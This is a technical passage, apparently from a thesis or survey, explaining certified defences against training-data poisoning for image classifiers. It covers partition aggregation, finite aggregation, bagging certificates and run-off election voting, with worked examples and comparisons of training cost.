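With 50 votes, a DPA prediction needs a margin of 48 to withstand 24 poisons. A unanimous vote is enough, and so is a 49-to-1 vote if the dissenting vote is for a class listed after the winner. If that class is listed before the winner, the tie rule reduces the margin to 47, and the prediction has no certificate against 24 poisons.

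With d = 32 there are 1,600 models, and the simpler rule requires a margin of 24 × 64 = 1,536. Up to 31 models can vote for a single class listed before the winner, since 1,569 − 31 − 1 = 1,537. FA therefore allows nearly 2% of its models to dissent, while DPA allows none. Many predictions on GTSRB are close to the limit (DPA's certified fraction falls by more than 23 points between 22 and 24 poisons), so one vote decides many of them. Setting d = 8 already gives most of this benefit, with seven of 400 models allowed to dissent. On MNIST, where DPA already has 1,200 votes, the effect is negligible.

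### Very large spread degrees and random bagging

FA's gains were still growing at d = 32, but each doubling of d doubles the number of models to train. Based on the distribution of leads implied by DPA's certified fractions, the average gain would be roughly 60 poisons on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 if every radius reached the averaging limit. FA achieves about a fifth of this at d = 32.

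Infinite aggregation, the limit of finite aggregation for very large d, is the same classifier as binomial selection. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) derived certificates for binomial selection and two other kinds of random sampling in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. The other two draw a fixed number of samples, one with replacement and one without. In their experiments, all three certified nearly the same share of test images, except on a small two-digit task with ten images per model.

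If the exact vote were known, the guarantee would be strong. Suppose that dog has 48% of the infinite vote and cat 28%, with k = 50, and the attacker inserts r images. A random training subset contains none of them with probability 0.98^r, and models trained on such subsets vote as before. In the worst case all the others vote cat, so dog still leads if

0.98^r × (1 + 0.2) > 1,

which holds for up to nine insertions. Wang and colleagues' certificate for the infinite case allows at most eight, because it adds up the effects of the inserted images and counts a subset twice if it contains two of them. They present it as a link between the two families of defences and do not propose it as a defence in its own right.

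In practice the defender can only estimate the vote and must allow for sampling error. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) trained 1,000 models on random samples drawn with replacement. They used the models' votes to compute a lower bound on the winner's true share and an upper bound on the runner-up's. The chance that any certificate in the test set is wrong is at most 0.1%, so with 10,000 test images and ten classes, each bound may have at most a one in a hundred million chance of failing.

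Bounds that strict are wide, so if 480 of the 1,000 models vote dog and 280 vote cat, dog's share could be as low as 39% and cat's as high as 36%. The provable lead shrinks from 20 points to about 3, and the number of insertions the prediction can withstand falls from nine to one. If the two bounds overlap, the method abstains. In the earlier example, with the same vote shares and k = 50, DPA gave a radius of 4 with 50 models and FA gave a radius of 6 with 800.

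FA avoids this loss because it counts the votes of a fixed set of models. Keeping one random collection of training subsets would avoid it too, but some images might then appear in many subsets. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, point out that a few such images could influence more than half the models. Their alternative, hash bagging, uses several hash functions. Each function splits the data into separate subsets, so an image reaches only one model per function. With d functions and k subsets each, there are kd models and each image reaches d of them, as in FA. But in the worst case, an attacker could craft an image that every function assigns to a model that voted for the winner. In FA, an image can reach only kd possible combinations of models, and the defender can check the votes of each one.

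The published comparisons between deterministic and random methods also depend on the kind of attack. Jia and colleagues count an altered image as one change, whereas DPA and FA count it as two poisons, a removal and an insertion. DPA's lead on CIFAR-10 at 10 and 20 poisons therefore applies to insertions or removals. Against ten altered images, DPA certifies 34.01% with k = 250 and FA certifies 37.56% with d = 16, while the random methods certify less than 40%, so the order is unclear. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of test images against 100 altered images, and FA with d = 32 certified 88.49% against the same attack, counted as 200 poisons. Their base models each trained on 100 digits, twice as many as FA's, so comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of random sampling.

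## How a two-round vote works and how its guarantee is computed

Finite aggregation changes which data each model trains on. The run-off election (ROE), which Rezaei and colleagues presented at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, changes only how the defender counts the votes, so anyone with a DPA ensemble can switch to it without training another model. Its guarantee is easiest to derive for disjoint training subsets, where each poison can affect only one model. Overlapping subsets need a more careful count because one poison can affect several models.

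### The two rounds

Each base model computes a score, or logit, for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. In the first round of ROE, each model votes for its predicted class, and the two classes with the most votes become finalists. In the second round, each model votes for whichever finalist it scores higher, and the finalist with more votes wins. DPA's tie rule applies in both rounds.

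Ooi's Imperial College London thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, illustrates the rule with six models. Three score cat highest, two score dog highest and one scores horse highest, so cat and dog become the finalists. The model that chose horse scores cat above dog, so its second-round vote goes to cat, whose lead grows from 3–2 to 4–2. The second round reuses the scores from the first, so the defender doesn't run the models again.

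In the second round, each model casts one vote for whichever of the two classes it scores higher, regardless of the margin. If the defender added up the scores instead, one poisoned model could outweigh all the others by giving the attacker's class an enormous score. With one vote per model, a poisoned model can do no more damage in the second round than in the first. Comparing raw logits gives the same votes as comparing the probabilities that networks usually compute from them, because the conversion keeps the classes in the same order.

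The scores of models that chose a third class may still help decide between the two finalists, because picking the better of two classes is easier than picking the best of ten. If the correct class is a finalist, these models have all misclassified the image, but one that mistakes a cat for a horse may still score cat well above dog.

Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that ROE can slightly lower accuracy on clean data. Suppose that 20 of 50 models correctly choose cat, 18 choose dog and 12 choose something else. A plurality vote classifies the image correctly, but if eight of the last 12 models score dog above cat, dog wins the run-off by 26 to 24. The run-off can also correct an error when the right class came second in the first round. If the right class finishes third or lower, both methods misclassify the image.

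### How an attacker can change the result

Suppose the ensemble predicts cat, and dog is the losing finalist. For the prediction to change, cat must either miss the run-off or lose it. An attacker can bring this about in the following ways:

- Two other classes overtake cat in the first round, so cat never reaches the run-off.
- Dog beats cat in the run-off.
- A class that had missed the run-off, such as horse, overtakes dog in the first round and then beats cat in the run-off.

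There are no other possibilities. If cat is still a finalist after the attack, it can lose only to the other finalist, and any class except dog must have overtaken dog to reach the second round.

The attacker does all the poisoning for both parts of the last attack before training, and the defender then holds both rounds with the poisoned models. A single poisoned model can contribute to both parts, because the attacker may control all of its scores. If it now scores horse highest, it votes for horse in the first round and again in a run-off between horse and cat.

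Rezaei and colleagues compute the guarantee from two kinds of certificate. A one-against-one certificate is a lower bound on the number of poisons an attacker needs to make one given class overtake another. A two-against-one certificate is the same kind of bound for making two given classes both overtake a third. ROE can be combined with any method that supplies these bounds, however the training subsets are formed.

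The attacker needs at least as many poisons as the smallest of these:

- for each pair of other classes, the two-against-one certificate for both to overtake cat in the first round;
- the one-against-one certificate for dog to overtake cat in the run-off;
- for each class that missed the run-off, the larger of two one-against-one certificates, one for overtaking dog in the first round and one for beating cat head to head.

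The minimum is there because the attacker can choose whichever attack needs the fewest poisons. The maximum is there because the last attack has two requirements, and the same poisons may count toward both. If horse needs at least five poisons to overtake dog and at least 12 to beat cat, the attacker needs at least 12 in all, not 17, because five of the 12 might count toward both requirements.

The head-to-head certificates require the defender to count votes in run-offs that never took place. This is easy because every model's scores show how it would vote between any two classes.

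The winner can be the class that came second in the first round. In the example where dog won the run-off by 26 to 24, cat led dog in the first round, so an attacker who wants to eliminate dog needs to move only one more class ahead of it. The same formulas cover this case, with the number of poisoned samples needed to move a class ahead of dog set to zero if that class is already ahead.

### Counting poisons against one rival

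The calculation is simplest in terms of the gap, which is the net number of votes a rival must gain to get ahead. The gap is the margin plus one. If cat has 24 votes and dog has 14, and cat wins ties, the margin is 10 and the gap is 11. The rival is ahead once the gap is zero or negative.

With disjoint subsets, one poison can reduce the gap by at most 2, as in the DPA proof. The one-against-one certificate is therefore

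poisons needed = ⌈gap / 2⌉,

or zero if the rival is already ahead. The same formula applies to both rounds. The defender puts in first-choice votes to see whether a class reaches the run-off and head-to-head votes to see whether it wins.

This number is one more than the certified radius. With a gap of 11, the attacker needs six poisons, so the prediction is safe against five, the same radius that DPA's formula gives for a margin of 10. For ROE, Rezaei and colleagues likewise compute the fewest poisons that might change the prediction and guarantee it against any smaller number, while Ooi subtracts one at the end to get the radius. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, which applies ROE to models that each see different features of the input, works with radii from the start by halving margins and rounding down. Subtracting one at the end and rounding down give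 the same answer, but combining formulas from different papers can easily lead to an off-by-one error.

### Counting poisons against two rivals

To eliminate cat in the first round, the attacker needs two classes ahead of it, say dog and horse. If a poison turns a cat vote into a dog vote, cat's gap to dog falls by 2, and its gap to horse falls by 1 because cat has lost a vote. Turning a cat vote into a horse vote reduces the gap to horse by 2 and the gap to dog by 1. No other change helps the attacker more. For example, turning a frog vote into a dog vote reduces the gap to dog by 1 and doesn't change the gap to horse.

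At each step the attacker therefore has two options worth considering, and a short recursion finds the better sequence. Let need(a, b) be the number of poisons that bring both gaps, a and b, to zero or below. If both are there already, the answer is zero. Otherwise,

need(a, b) = 1 + the smaller of need(a − 2, b − 1) and need(a − 1, b − 2).

Rezaei and colleagues solve this by dynamic programming, which means filling in a table from the smallest gaps upwards so that each entry uses only earlier ones. They stop the recursion once the smaller gap is 1 or less. The attacker then aims every remaining poison at the other rival, so the number of poisons still needed is half the larger gap, rounded up. If the smaller gap is exactly 1, the first of those poisons also closes it.

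The first entries of the table are:

| Gap to one rival | Other gap 1 | Other gap 2 | Other gap 3 | Other gap 4 | Other gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

For instance, if the gaps are 4 and 4, the first poison reduces them to 2 and 3, the second can reduce them to 1 and 1, and the third closes both.

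For 50 models, the table has 52 rows and 52 columns, enough for every gap from 0 to 51. The defender fills it in once and uses it for every test image. Each image requires one lookup for each pair of classes that excludes the predicted class. That is 36 lookups for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 861 for the 43 traffic signs of GTSRB, which take far less computation than running the models.

The recursion also has a simple solution. Suppose the attacker uses n poisons and aims x of them at the first rival. The first gap falls by n + x and the second by 2n − x. A suitable x between 0 and n exists exactly when 2n is at least a, 2n is at least b, and 3n is at least a + b. So need(a, b) is the largest of

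⌈a / 2⌉, ⌈b / 2⌉ and ⌈(a + b) / 3⌉,

or zero if neither gap is positive. When one rival is far behind the other, the attacker spends everything on the weaker one, and the stronger one gets ahead because the leading class keeps losing votes. When the rivals are closer together, the sum of the two gaps decides, because each poison takes 3 off it.

### A vote among 50 models

Suppose a DPA ensemble of 50 models classifies a photograph of a cat. Cat gets 24 votes, dog 14, horse 6 and frog 6. The classes are numbered 0 to 3 in that order, so cat wins every tie and dog wins ties against horse and frog. Under plurality voting, cat's margin over dog is 10 and the certified radius is 5.

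Cat and dog are the finalists. Of the 12 models that voted for horse or frog, eight score cat above dog and four score dog above cat. Cat therefore wins the run-off by 32 to 18. Suppose also that cat would beat either horse or frog by 36 to 14.

| Attack | Gaps to close | Poisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and horse (or dog and frog) overtake cat in the first round | 11 and 19 | 10 |
| Horse and frog overtake cat in the first round | 19 and 19 | 13 |
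| Dog beats cat in the run-off | 15 | 8 |
| Horse (or frog) overtakes dog, then beats cat | 9, and 23 head to head | 12 |

In the first row, the gaps sum to 30, a third of which is 10, and half of 19 also rounds up to 10. Ten poisons are enough because the attacker can move one cat vote to dog and nine to horse, which leaves cat with 14 votes and the other two with 15 each. Nine poisons would leave cat with 15 votes and the other two with 29 between them, too few for both to reach 16.

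The second row requires more poisons because both rivals start from six votes. A third of 38 is 12.67, so the attacker needs 13.

In the run-off, cat leads dog by 14 votes and wins ties, so the gap is 15 and it takes eight poisons for dog to win. Seven would only produce a 25–25 tie.

To reach the run-off, horse must make up a gap of 9 on dog, which leads by 8 and wins ties. That takes 5 poisons. To beat cat head to head, horse must make up a gap of 23, which takes 12 poisons. Horse has to do both to win, so the attack needs at least 12 poisons.

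The smallest successful attack needs eight poisons, so ROE certifies a radius of 7, compared with 5 for the plurality vote. Six poisons can turn six cat votes into dog votes. Dog then leads the first round by 20 to 18 and would win a plurality election, but cat still wins the run-off by 26 to 24.

All of the gain comes from the 12 models that chose neither finalist in the first round. In the second round, eight of them vote for cat and four for dog, which raises cat's margin from 10 to 14 and the radius by 2. The eight-to-four split is close to the ratio of first-round votes for cat and dog, 24 to 14. If the remaining models always split in the same ratio as the finalists' first-round votes, the second round would enlarge every lead in proportion.

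As in DPA, the radius can't exceed half the number of models.

### When the second round does not help

With only two classes, both reach the run-off and there are no third-class votes to recover, so the second round repeats the first. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* notes that ROE is identical to plurality voting in this case.

With three or more classes, a close first round can cancel the benefit. Suppose cat has 18 votes, dog 16 and horse 16, and every model that didn't choose cat ranks it second. Cat would win a run-off against either rival by 34 to 16. But both gaps in the first round are only 3, so two poisons can eliminate cat by moving one of its votes to dog and another to horse. The radius is therefore 1, the same as in a plurality vote.

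Elimination limits the gain less when the lead is larger. If two rivals are tied, the number of poisons needed to eliminate the winner is about two thirds of their vote gap to the winner, while overtaking the winner in a plurality vote takes half the gap. Even a unanimous second round could then raise the radius by only about a third. With 26 votes for cat and 12 each for dog and horse, ROE can certify a radius of at most 9, compared with 7 for plurality voting.

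ROE can also give a smaller radius than a plurality vote. Suppose 30 models classify a photograph as an airplane, 15 as an automobile and five as a truck, with ties resolved in that order. Automobiles and trucks look alike, so the models that chose one of them rank the other second. In a plurality vote, these models are split between two classes, so airplane leads automobile by 15 and the radius is 7. In the run-off, the five models that chose truck vote for automobile, so airplane wins by only 30 to 20 and the radius is 5. In general, the margin over the other finalist grows only if more than half of the models that chose a third class score the winner above that finalist.

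A class that missed the run-off can be even more dangerous. Suppose cat has 24 votes and dog and horse have 13 each, with the tie rule putting dog in the run-off. The models that voted for horse all score cat above dog, so cat wins by 37 to 13. But the models that voted for dog all score horse above cat, so horse would beat cat by 26 to 24. One poison that changes a dog vote to a horse vote therefore puts horse in the run-off, where it wins. ROE's radius is 0 here, compared with 5 for plurality voting.

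These are constructed cases, and favourable patterns must be more common in practice, since Rezaei and colleagues report that adding ROE to DPA or FA raises the certified fraction by up to three to four percentage points. A defender can't avoid the unfavourable cases by checking both radii for each image and using the rule with the larger one, because the attacker can influence the votes that determine the choice. The combined procedure would need its own proof.

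Some of the losses come from the certificate, not the voting rule. If the five truck models in the airplane example instead rank airplane second, while the automobile models still rank truck second, airplane wins the run-off by 35 to 15, and automobile would need 11 poisons to reverse that. But the certificate must also account for truck. Truck needs at least six poisons to overtake automobile in the first round, and at least six to beat airplane, which leads it 30 to 20 head to head. The certificate uses the larger of these two bounds, which is six here, so the certified radius is still 5.

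In fact, six poisons can't both get truck into the second round and make it beat airplane there. The quickest way for truck to overtake automobile is to take votes from it, but the automobile models already score truck above airplane, so changing them doesn't help truck in the head-to-head vote. To win that vote, the attacker has to change six airplane models. Truck then has 11 first-round votes to automobile's 15, so the attacker must also change three automobile models, for a total of nine poisons. Eliminating airplane would take 14. The true radius is therefore 8, one more than plurality voting achieves, even if the attacker fully controls every poisoned model.

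In research on elections, the margin of victory is the exact minimum number of voters an attacker must change to alter the winner. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* that earlier work had shown how to compute it in polynomial time for plurality with run-off. The problem is NP-hard for some other voting rules, including single transferable vote, which eliminates one candidate at a time. Plurality with run-off is the same rule as ROE if each model ranks the classes by its scores, so with disjoint subsets the defender could replace the simple maximum with an exact count using a manageable amount of computation.

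## Computing the guarantee when a two-round vote meets overlapping training sets

To combine run-off elections with finite aggregation, Rezaei and colleagues keep the two-round vote and replace the two certificates behind its guarantee. Both certificates must now allow for a poison that reaches d models. Wang and colleagues' bound already does this for a single rival. The recursion used for disjoint subsets no longer works when two rivals must both overtake the winner, so Rezaei and colleagues replace it with a bound on the sum of the two gaps.

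### Why the recursion fails

With disjoint subsets, the attacker can pick any model that voted for cat and switch its vote to dog or horse. All the cat voters are interchangeable, so the recursion only has to track the two gaps as the attack proceeds.

In FA, the attacker picks a bucket to poison, and the shifts have already determined which d models receive it. One bucket may reach ten models that vote cat and another only six, so the effect of the next poison depends on which buckets are left. It also depends on which buckets the attacker has already poisoned, because a model that receives two poisoned buckets still casts only one vote.

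A larger table, filled in one bucket at a time, could deal with part of this by storing the best result for every combination of gaps. With 800 models and 800 buckets, it would need about half a billion entries for each pair of rivals and each test image. It would still count shared models twice.

### One rival

The one-against-one certificate restates FA's inequality as a number of poisons. As before, a bucket's poisoning power is the sum of 2 for each of its models that voted for the class under attack and 1 for each that voted for a third class. The certificate is the number of these powers, added from largest to smallest, needed to cover the gap.

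The class under attack is sometimes a class other than the predicted one. If cat and dog are the finalists and horse must overtake dog to reach the run-off, the powers count 2 for each dog voter and 1 for each cat voter, since switching a cat voter to horse closes the gap with dog by only one vote.

For the run-off, the defender applies the same procedure to the head-to-head votes. Every model now votes for one of two classes, so a bucket's power is twice the number of its models that prefer the winner. Suppose a bucket reaches ten models that chose cat, three that chose dog and three that chose horse. Its first-round power in favour of dog is 23. Its run-off power is 26 if the three horse voters prefer cat to dog, and 20 if they prefer dog.

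The votes that cat recovers in the second round therefore widen its lead but also give the attacker more votes to take away. In the earlier 50-model example, cat led dog by 24 votes to 14 in the first round and 32 to 18 in the run-off. If 800 FA models voted in the same proportions, the gap would grow from 161 to 225, and the average power of a bucket would rise from 19.2 to about 20.5. By the averaging argument, the largest possible radius against dog would rise from 8 to 10, while DPA's radius rises from 5 to 7.

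### Two rivals at once

To keep cat out of the run-off, the attacker must bring two gaps to zero or below, such as cat's gaps to dog and to horse. Rezaei and colleagues use an idea from duality theory in optimisation. If both gaps are zero or negative, so is their sum, and so is any weighted sum of them with no negative weights. An attacker who can't bring the sum to zero or below therefore can't bring both gaps to zero or below, and the sum is much easier to bound.

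The most that one affected model can take off the sum depends on its original vote:

- A cat voter can take off 3. If it switches to dog, the gap to dog falls by 2 and the gap to horse by 1.
- A model that voted for some class other than these three can take off 1, by switching to dog or horse.
- A dog or horse voter can take off nothing. If it switches from dog to horse, one gap falls by 1 and the other rises by 1.

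Adding these numbers over the d models that receive a bucket gives the bucket's power against the sum of the gaps. As before, the defender counts how many of the largest powers it takes to cover that sum. The two-against-one certificate is the largest of this count and the two one-against-one counts, because the attacker has to make each rival overtake cat and also bring down the sum.

The one-against-one counts matter when one rival is far behind the other. If horse is already ahead of cat, its gap is negative, and the defender must keep the minus sign when adding it to the sum. Rounding the gap up to zero would be unsafe, because the attacker can give some of horse's surplus votes to dog without changing the sum.

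The proof of safety is the same as for FA, because no model's contribution is negative here either. If the r largest powers add up to less than the sum of the gaps, at least one gap is still positive after r poisons, so cat is still ahead of that rival.

The new bound is also never weaker than a simple adaptation of the recursion. The defender could apply the recursion to all kd models as if their subsets were disjoint, find how many votes the attacker must control, and divide by d. This in effect assumes that every model in a poisoned bucket had voted for cat, which gives each bucket the most power a real bucket can have, 2d against one gap and 3d against the sum.

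### Twelve models

The ring of twelve models from the discussion of FA is small enough to check by hand. The models vote cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, and then the same six again. Each bucket goes to two neighbouring models, so k = 6 and d = 2. Suppose cat wins every tie, dog wins ties with deer and bird, and every model that does not vote for cat ranks it second.

Cat has six votes and each other class has two, so cat and dog are the finalists. Cat's first-round gap over each other class is 5. In the run-off, cat beats dog 10 to 2, a gap of 9.

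| | Dog overtakes cat in the first round | Dog and deer both overtake cat | Dog beats cat in the run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the 4 cat-and-dog buckets | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Power of the 4 cat-and-deer buckets | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Power of the 4 cat-and-bird buckets | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap, or sum of gaps | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Poisons needed | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Two poisons might put either dog or deer ahead of cat in the first round, so if we used only the one-against-one counts, we could not rule out an attacker eliminating cat with two poisons. The sum rules this out, because the two most powerful buckets can reduce the total of 10 by only 8. Poisoning two separate cat-and-bird buckets can bring cat, dog and deer level at four votes each, and cat wins the ties. A third poison, which turns one more cat vote into a deer vote, eliminates cat, so the bound of 3 is exact here. The bound is also 3 for the other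 pairs of rivals.

The remaining attack is to make deer or bird replace dog in the run-off and then beat cat. Deer needs one poison to overtake dog, but at least three to overcome a 10 to 2 deficit against cat. Every attack needs at least three poisons, so the certified radius is 2.

Neither refinement achieves this alone. With a plurality vote, the same twelve models have a radius of 1. Six DPA models that vote in the same proportions (three for cat and one for each rival) also have a radius of 1 under ROE, because two poisons can leave cat with one vote and give dog and deer two each. The two-poison attack that beats FA's plurality vote puts dog ahead of cat by six votes to four. In the run-off, the models still voting for deer and bird choose cat, which ties the vote at six each, and cat wins the tie.

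### Close first rounds

Overlapping subsets can in principle help more against elimination than against a single rival. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the winner's leads over the two rivals, as shares of all the votes. The average power of a bucket against the sum of the gaps is d(1 + δ₁ + δ₂). Ignoring ties and rounding, the summed-gap count is therefore at most

k(δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 + δ₁ + δ₂),

compared with k(δ₁ + δ₂) / 3 for disjoint subsets. In a very close vote the count can nearly triple, whereas the count for a single rival can at most double.

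Elimination limits ROE when the first round is close. In the earlier DPA vote of 18 for cat and 16 each for dog and horse, two poisons were enough to eliminate cat. With 800 FA models in the same proportions, the two gaps add up to 66 and the average bucket has a power of about 17, so eliminating cat could take up to four poisons.

But a spread degree of 16 is unlikely to achieve that. If the models voted independently, about six of the 800 buckets would reach eleven or more cat voters, and any two of those have a combined power of at least 66. Two poisons would probably still be enough unless d were much larger.

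### Where the bound is loose, and other weights

The two-round vote adds another source of looseness to the bound, besides FA's double counting of shared models, which Ooi avoids with an integer program. The defender computes three counts, one for each gap and one for the sum, and each uses the buckets most powerful for that count, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set of buckets for all three.

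Sixteen models in a ring, with k = 4 and d = 4, show the effect. In order, they vote cat, dog, cat, frog, frog, frog, horse, horse, and then cat and horse alternately four times. Each bucket goes to four neighbouring models, and cat wins ties. Cat and horse have six votes each, so the gap to horse is 1. Dog has one vote, so the gap to dog is 6. Some buckets reach two cat and two horse voters, which gives them a power of 6 against the gap to dog, enough to close it. One bucket reaches two cat voters, a dog voter and a frog voter, which gives it a power of 7 against the sum of the two gaps, enough to cover it. All three counts are therefore 1, yet no single poison can put both dog and horse ahead of cat. Using one of the first buckets to lift dog past cat takes too many votes from horse. The other bucket can only bring dog level with cat, and cat wins the tie.

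Counting the gap to dog twice and the gap to horse once proves this. The weighted total is 13. A cat voter can now take off 5, a frog voter 2, a horse voter 1 and a dog voter nothing, so both kinds of bucket have a power of 12 and no bucket has more. The attacker needs at least two poisons. (The radius for this particular image is 0 anyway, because horse and frog can eliminate cat with a single poison.)

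Any pair of non-negative weights gives a safe bound in this way, so the defender can try several pairs and keep the largest bound. Setting either weight to zero gives one of the one-against-one counts. With disjoint subsets, those two cases and equal weights are enough to give the exact answer to the recursion, so other weights can help only when buckets differ in the votes they reach.

In optimisation this method is called surrogate relaxation. Müller, Muñoz and colleagues (2019), in *On Generalized Surrogate Duality in Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming*, trace it to Glover, who also showed how to find the best weights for two inequalities in problems with yes-or-no variables. They note that the quality of the bound can depend heavily on the weights. Even the best weights may not give the exact answer; in one of their examples the true minimum is −0.37, but the best weights prove only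 that it is no lower than about −0.38.

Müller and colleagues got significantly stronger bounds by requiring the same solution to satisfy several weighted-sum constraints. For the run-off election, this would mean finding the smallest set of buckets that covers both gaps and their sum. Apart from the double counting, the result would be exact, because an attacker who controls the models in those buckets can divide their votes between the two rivals in any proportion. Finding the set is harder than sorting, because the best set may not contain the most powerful buckets for any one of these requirements.

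The smallest set of buckets that covers everything is at most three times as large as the simpler bound, because pooling the buckets behind the three separate counts gives such a set.

### The cost of the computation

The defender has to compute the bucket powers separately for each image, because they depend on how the models vote on that image. With disjoint subsets, the same table can be used for every image.

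With C classes, there are (C − 1)(C − 2)/2 pairs of rivals that might eliminate the winner and 3C − 4 one-against-one comparisons: C − 1 with the winner in the first round, C − 2 with the losing finalist, and C − 1 head to head. Each pair or comparison requires computing one power for each of the kd buckets and sorting once. The work therefore grows quadratically with the number of classes and linearly with the number of buckets, apart from a logarithmic factor for sorting.

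The defender can first count how many of a bucket's d models voted for each class, which avoids going through all d models again for every pair of rivals. If w models voted for the winner and v₁ and v₂ voted for the two rivals, the bucket's power against the sum is d + 2w − v₁ − v₂.

| Setting | Classes | Buckets | Lists to sort | Powers to compute per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k = 50, d = 16 | 10 | 800 | 62 | 49,600 |
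| GTSRB, k = 50, d = 32 | 43 | 1,600 | 986 | about 1.6 million |
| MNIST, k = 1,200, d = 32 | 10 | 38,400 | 62 | about 2.4 million |

Each power takes only a few additions once the defender has the vote counts, so even the MNIST calculation is small compared with running 38,400 neural networks on the image. But a thousand classes would give almost half a million pairs of rivals. The defender could skip most of them by computing the one-against-one counts first. The smallest count from the two ways of losing the run-off is an upper limit on the final answer, so the defender can skip any pair where it would take at least that many poisons for either rival alone to overtake the winner.

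## Certified gain set against training cost

Finite aggregation (FA) takes about d times as much training as DPA, while run-off election needs no extra training. To judge FA fairly, we should also compare it with other uses of the same computation. A reviewer of Rezaei and colleagues' paper suggested keeping DPA's disjoint subsets and training d models on each. This method, called boosted DPA or DPA*, accounts for most of the largest gains the paper reports.

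### The cost of training and prediction

DPA takes little compute to train because each of its k models trains on about 1/k of the data. One pass over all the subsets processes every sample once, the same as one pass for a single ordinary model. FA and DPA* process every sample d times.

On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card to train the 250 models for DPA+ROE, and about 47.3 hours to train the 4,000 models for FA with d = 16. Each model took about 43 seconds. With d = 32, training would take about four days on the same card. The models train independently, so a defender with many cards can finish sooner, but the total computation stays the same.

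Even DPA needs a lot of compute for prediction, because every model classifies every input. With k = 250, DPA runs 250 networks on each image, while an undefended classifier runs one. FA and DPA* with d = 16 each run 4,000. The run-off adds no network evaluations, and if the defender doesn't need a certificate for the prediction, the second round only requires one more count of the votes. For a service that classifies many images, the d-fold increase in prediction compute may matter more than the compute used for training, which happens only once for each version of the dataset.

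### Several random seeds for each subset

DPA* splits the data into k subsets exactly as DPA does. For each subset, the defender trains d models that differ only in their random seeds and averages their scores for each class. The class with the highest average gets that subset's one vote, so the defender trains k × d models but counts only k votes. If the defender also holds a run-off, the same averaged scores determine each subset's vote between the finalists.

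The certificate is the same as DPA's, because the d models trained on a subset share one vote. The proof already assumes that the attacker controls all d models, so the certificate holds even if one poisoned model outweighs the other d − 1 in the average.

Averaging removes some of the noise from random training. Suppose a model trained on a certain subset classifies a photograph as a dog with 65% of random seeds and as a cat with the rest. In DPA, that subset's vote depends on which seed the defender chose, but the average over 16 seeds will usually favour dog. If most of the 50 subsets are like this one, DPA gives dog about 32 votes and DPA* gives it many more, so the margin and the radius both grow.

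This benefit is limited because more seeds cannot correct an error that comes from the data. If a subset contains so few dogs that most seeds give the wrong answer, averaging makes the wrong answer more consistent. Once d is large enough to remove most of the noise, adding more models should change little. In nearly all the published results, DPA* reaches that point by d = 16.

### Gains from the run-off alone

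Rezaei and colleagues added the run-off to all three kinds of ensemble. The table gives the largest gain in certified fraction on each dataset, in percentage points.

| Ensemble | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 4.73 | 4.17 | 4.02 |
| FA | 4.79 | 4.73 | 3.54 |
| DPA* | 3.49 | 3.70 | 3.44 |

(For DPA, the paper's running text gives lower maxima on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 3.14 and 3.18, than its detailed results.)

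The gains are similar across the three rows, which suggests that the run-off uses information the other methods don't. DPA* gains slightly less than DPA on every dataset, probably because its averaged votes are more often right in the first round, so the run-off has fewer votes for a third class to recover.

The run-off election raises the certified fraction little when there are few poisons, and sometimes lowers it. On GTSRB with 5 poisons, adding the run-off to finite aggregation (FA) changed the certified fraction by between −0.25 and +0.1 points. With so few poisons, the certified fraction is close to ordinary accuracy, which the run-off can slightly reduce.

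The gain in certified fraction tends to grow with the number of poisons. For FA with d = 16 on MNIST, it rose from 0.05 points at 100 poisons to 4.79 at 500. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the use of more votes, since a given number of poisons then corrupts a smaller share of them. But the certified fraction also falls much faster at 500 poisons than at 100, so the same increase in radius moves more images past the threshold.

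Ooi retrained many of these ensembles and found that, on MNIST, the run-off raised DPA's certified fraction from 77.24% to 79.50% at 300 poisons and from 32.44% to 37.03% at 500. By interpolation, DPA alone certifies 79.50% of images at about 275 poisons and 37.03% at about 484. Between 300 and 500 poisons, the gain in certified fraction doubled, while the number of extra poisons tolerated at the same certified fraction fell from about 25 to about 16.

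### When the free method beats the expensive one

FA's advantage over DPA shrinks as the number of poisons grows, while the advantage from the run-off persists, so DPA+ROE eventually overtakes FA. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, Rezaei and colleagues found that DPA+ROE certified more images than FA with d = 32 at 15 or more poisons, using 1/32 as much training.

With a smaller spread degree d, FA falls behind DPA+ROE at fewer poisons. In Ooi's runs, FA with d = 16 still led at 5 poisons, 60.00% to 59.82%, but DPA+ROE led at 10, 48.99% to 48.16%. On GTSRB with k = 50, DPA+ROE already led at 5 poisons, 83.03% to 82.27%, and its lead grew to almost two percentage points at 10.

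No single set of MNIST runs covers both methods at every budget, but Ooi's DPA ensemble came within about 0.1 points of the earlier one at 100, 300 and 500 poisons, so comparing results across the two sets of runs is reasonable. DPA+ROE overtakes FA with d = 16 between 200 and 300 poisons. It overtakes FA with d = 32 between 300 poisons, where it trails 79.50% to 80.17%, and 500, where it leads 37.03% to 31.09%.

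A defender who expects only a few poisons can therefore still gain from FA. On CIFAR-10 at 5 poisons, FA with d = 32 certified 61.31% of images, about 1.5 percentage points more than DPA+ROE. That gain is small for 31 extra rounds of training. The run-off can also be added to FA.

### Radius for cost

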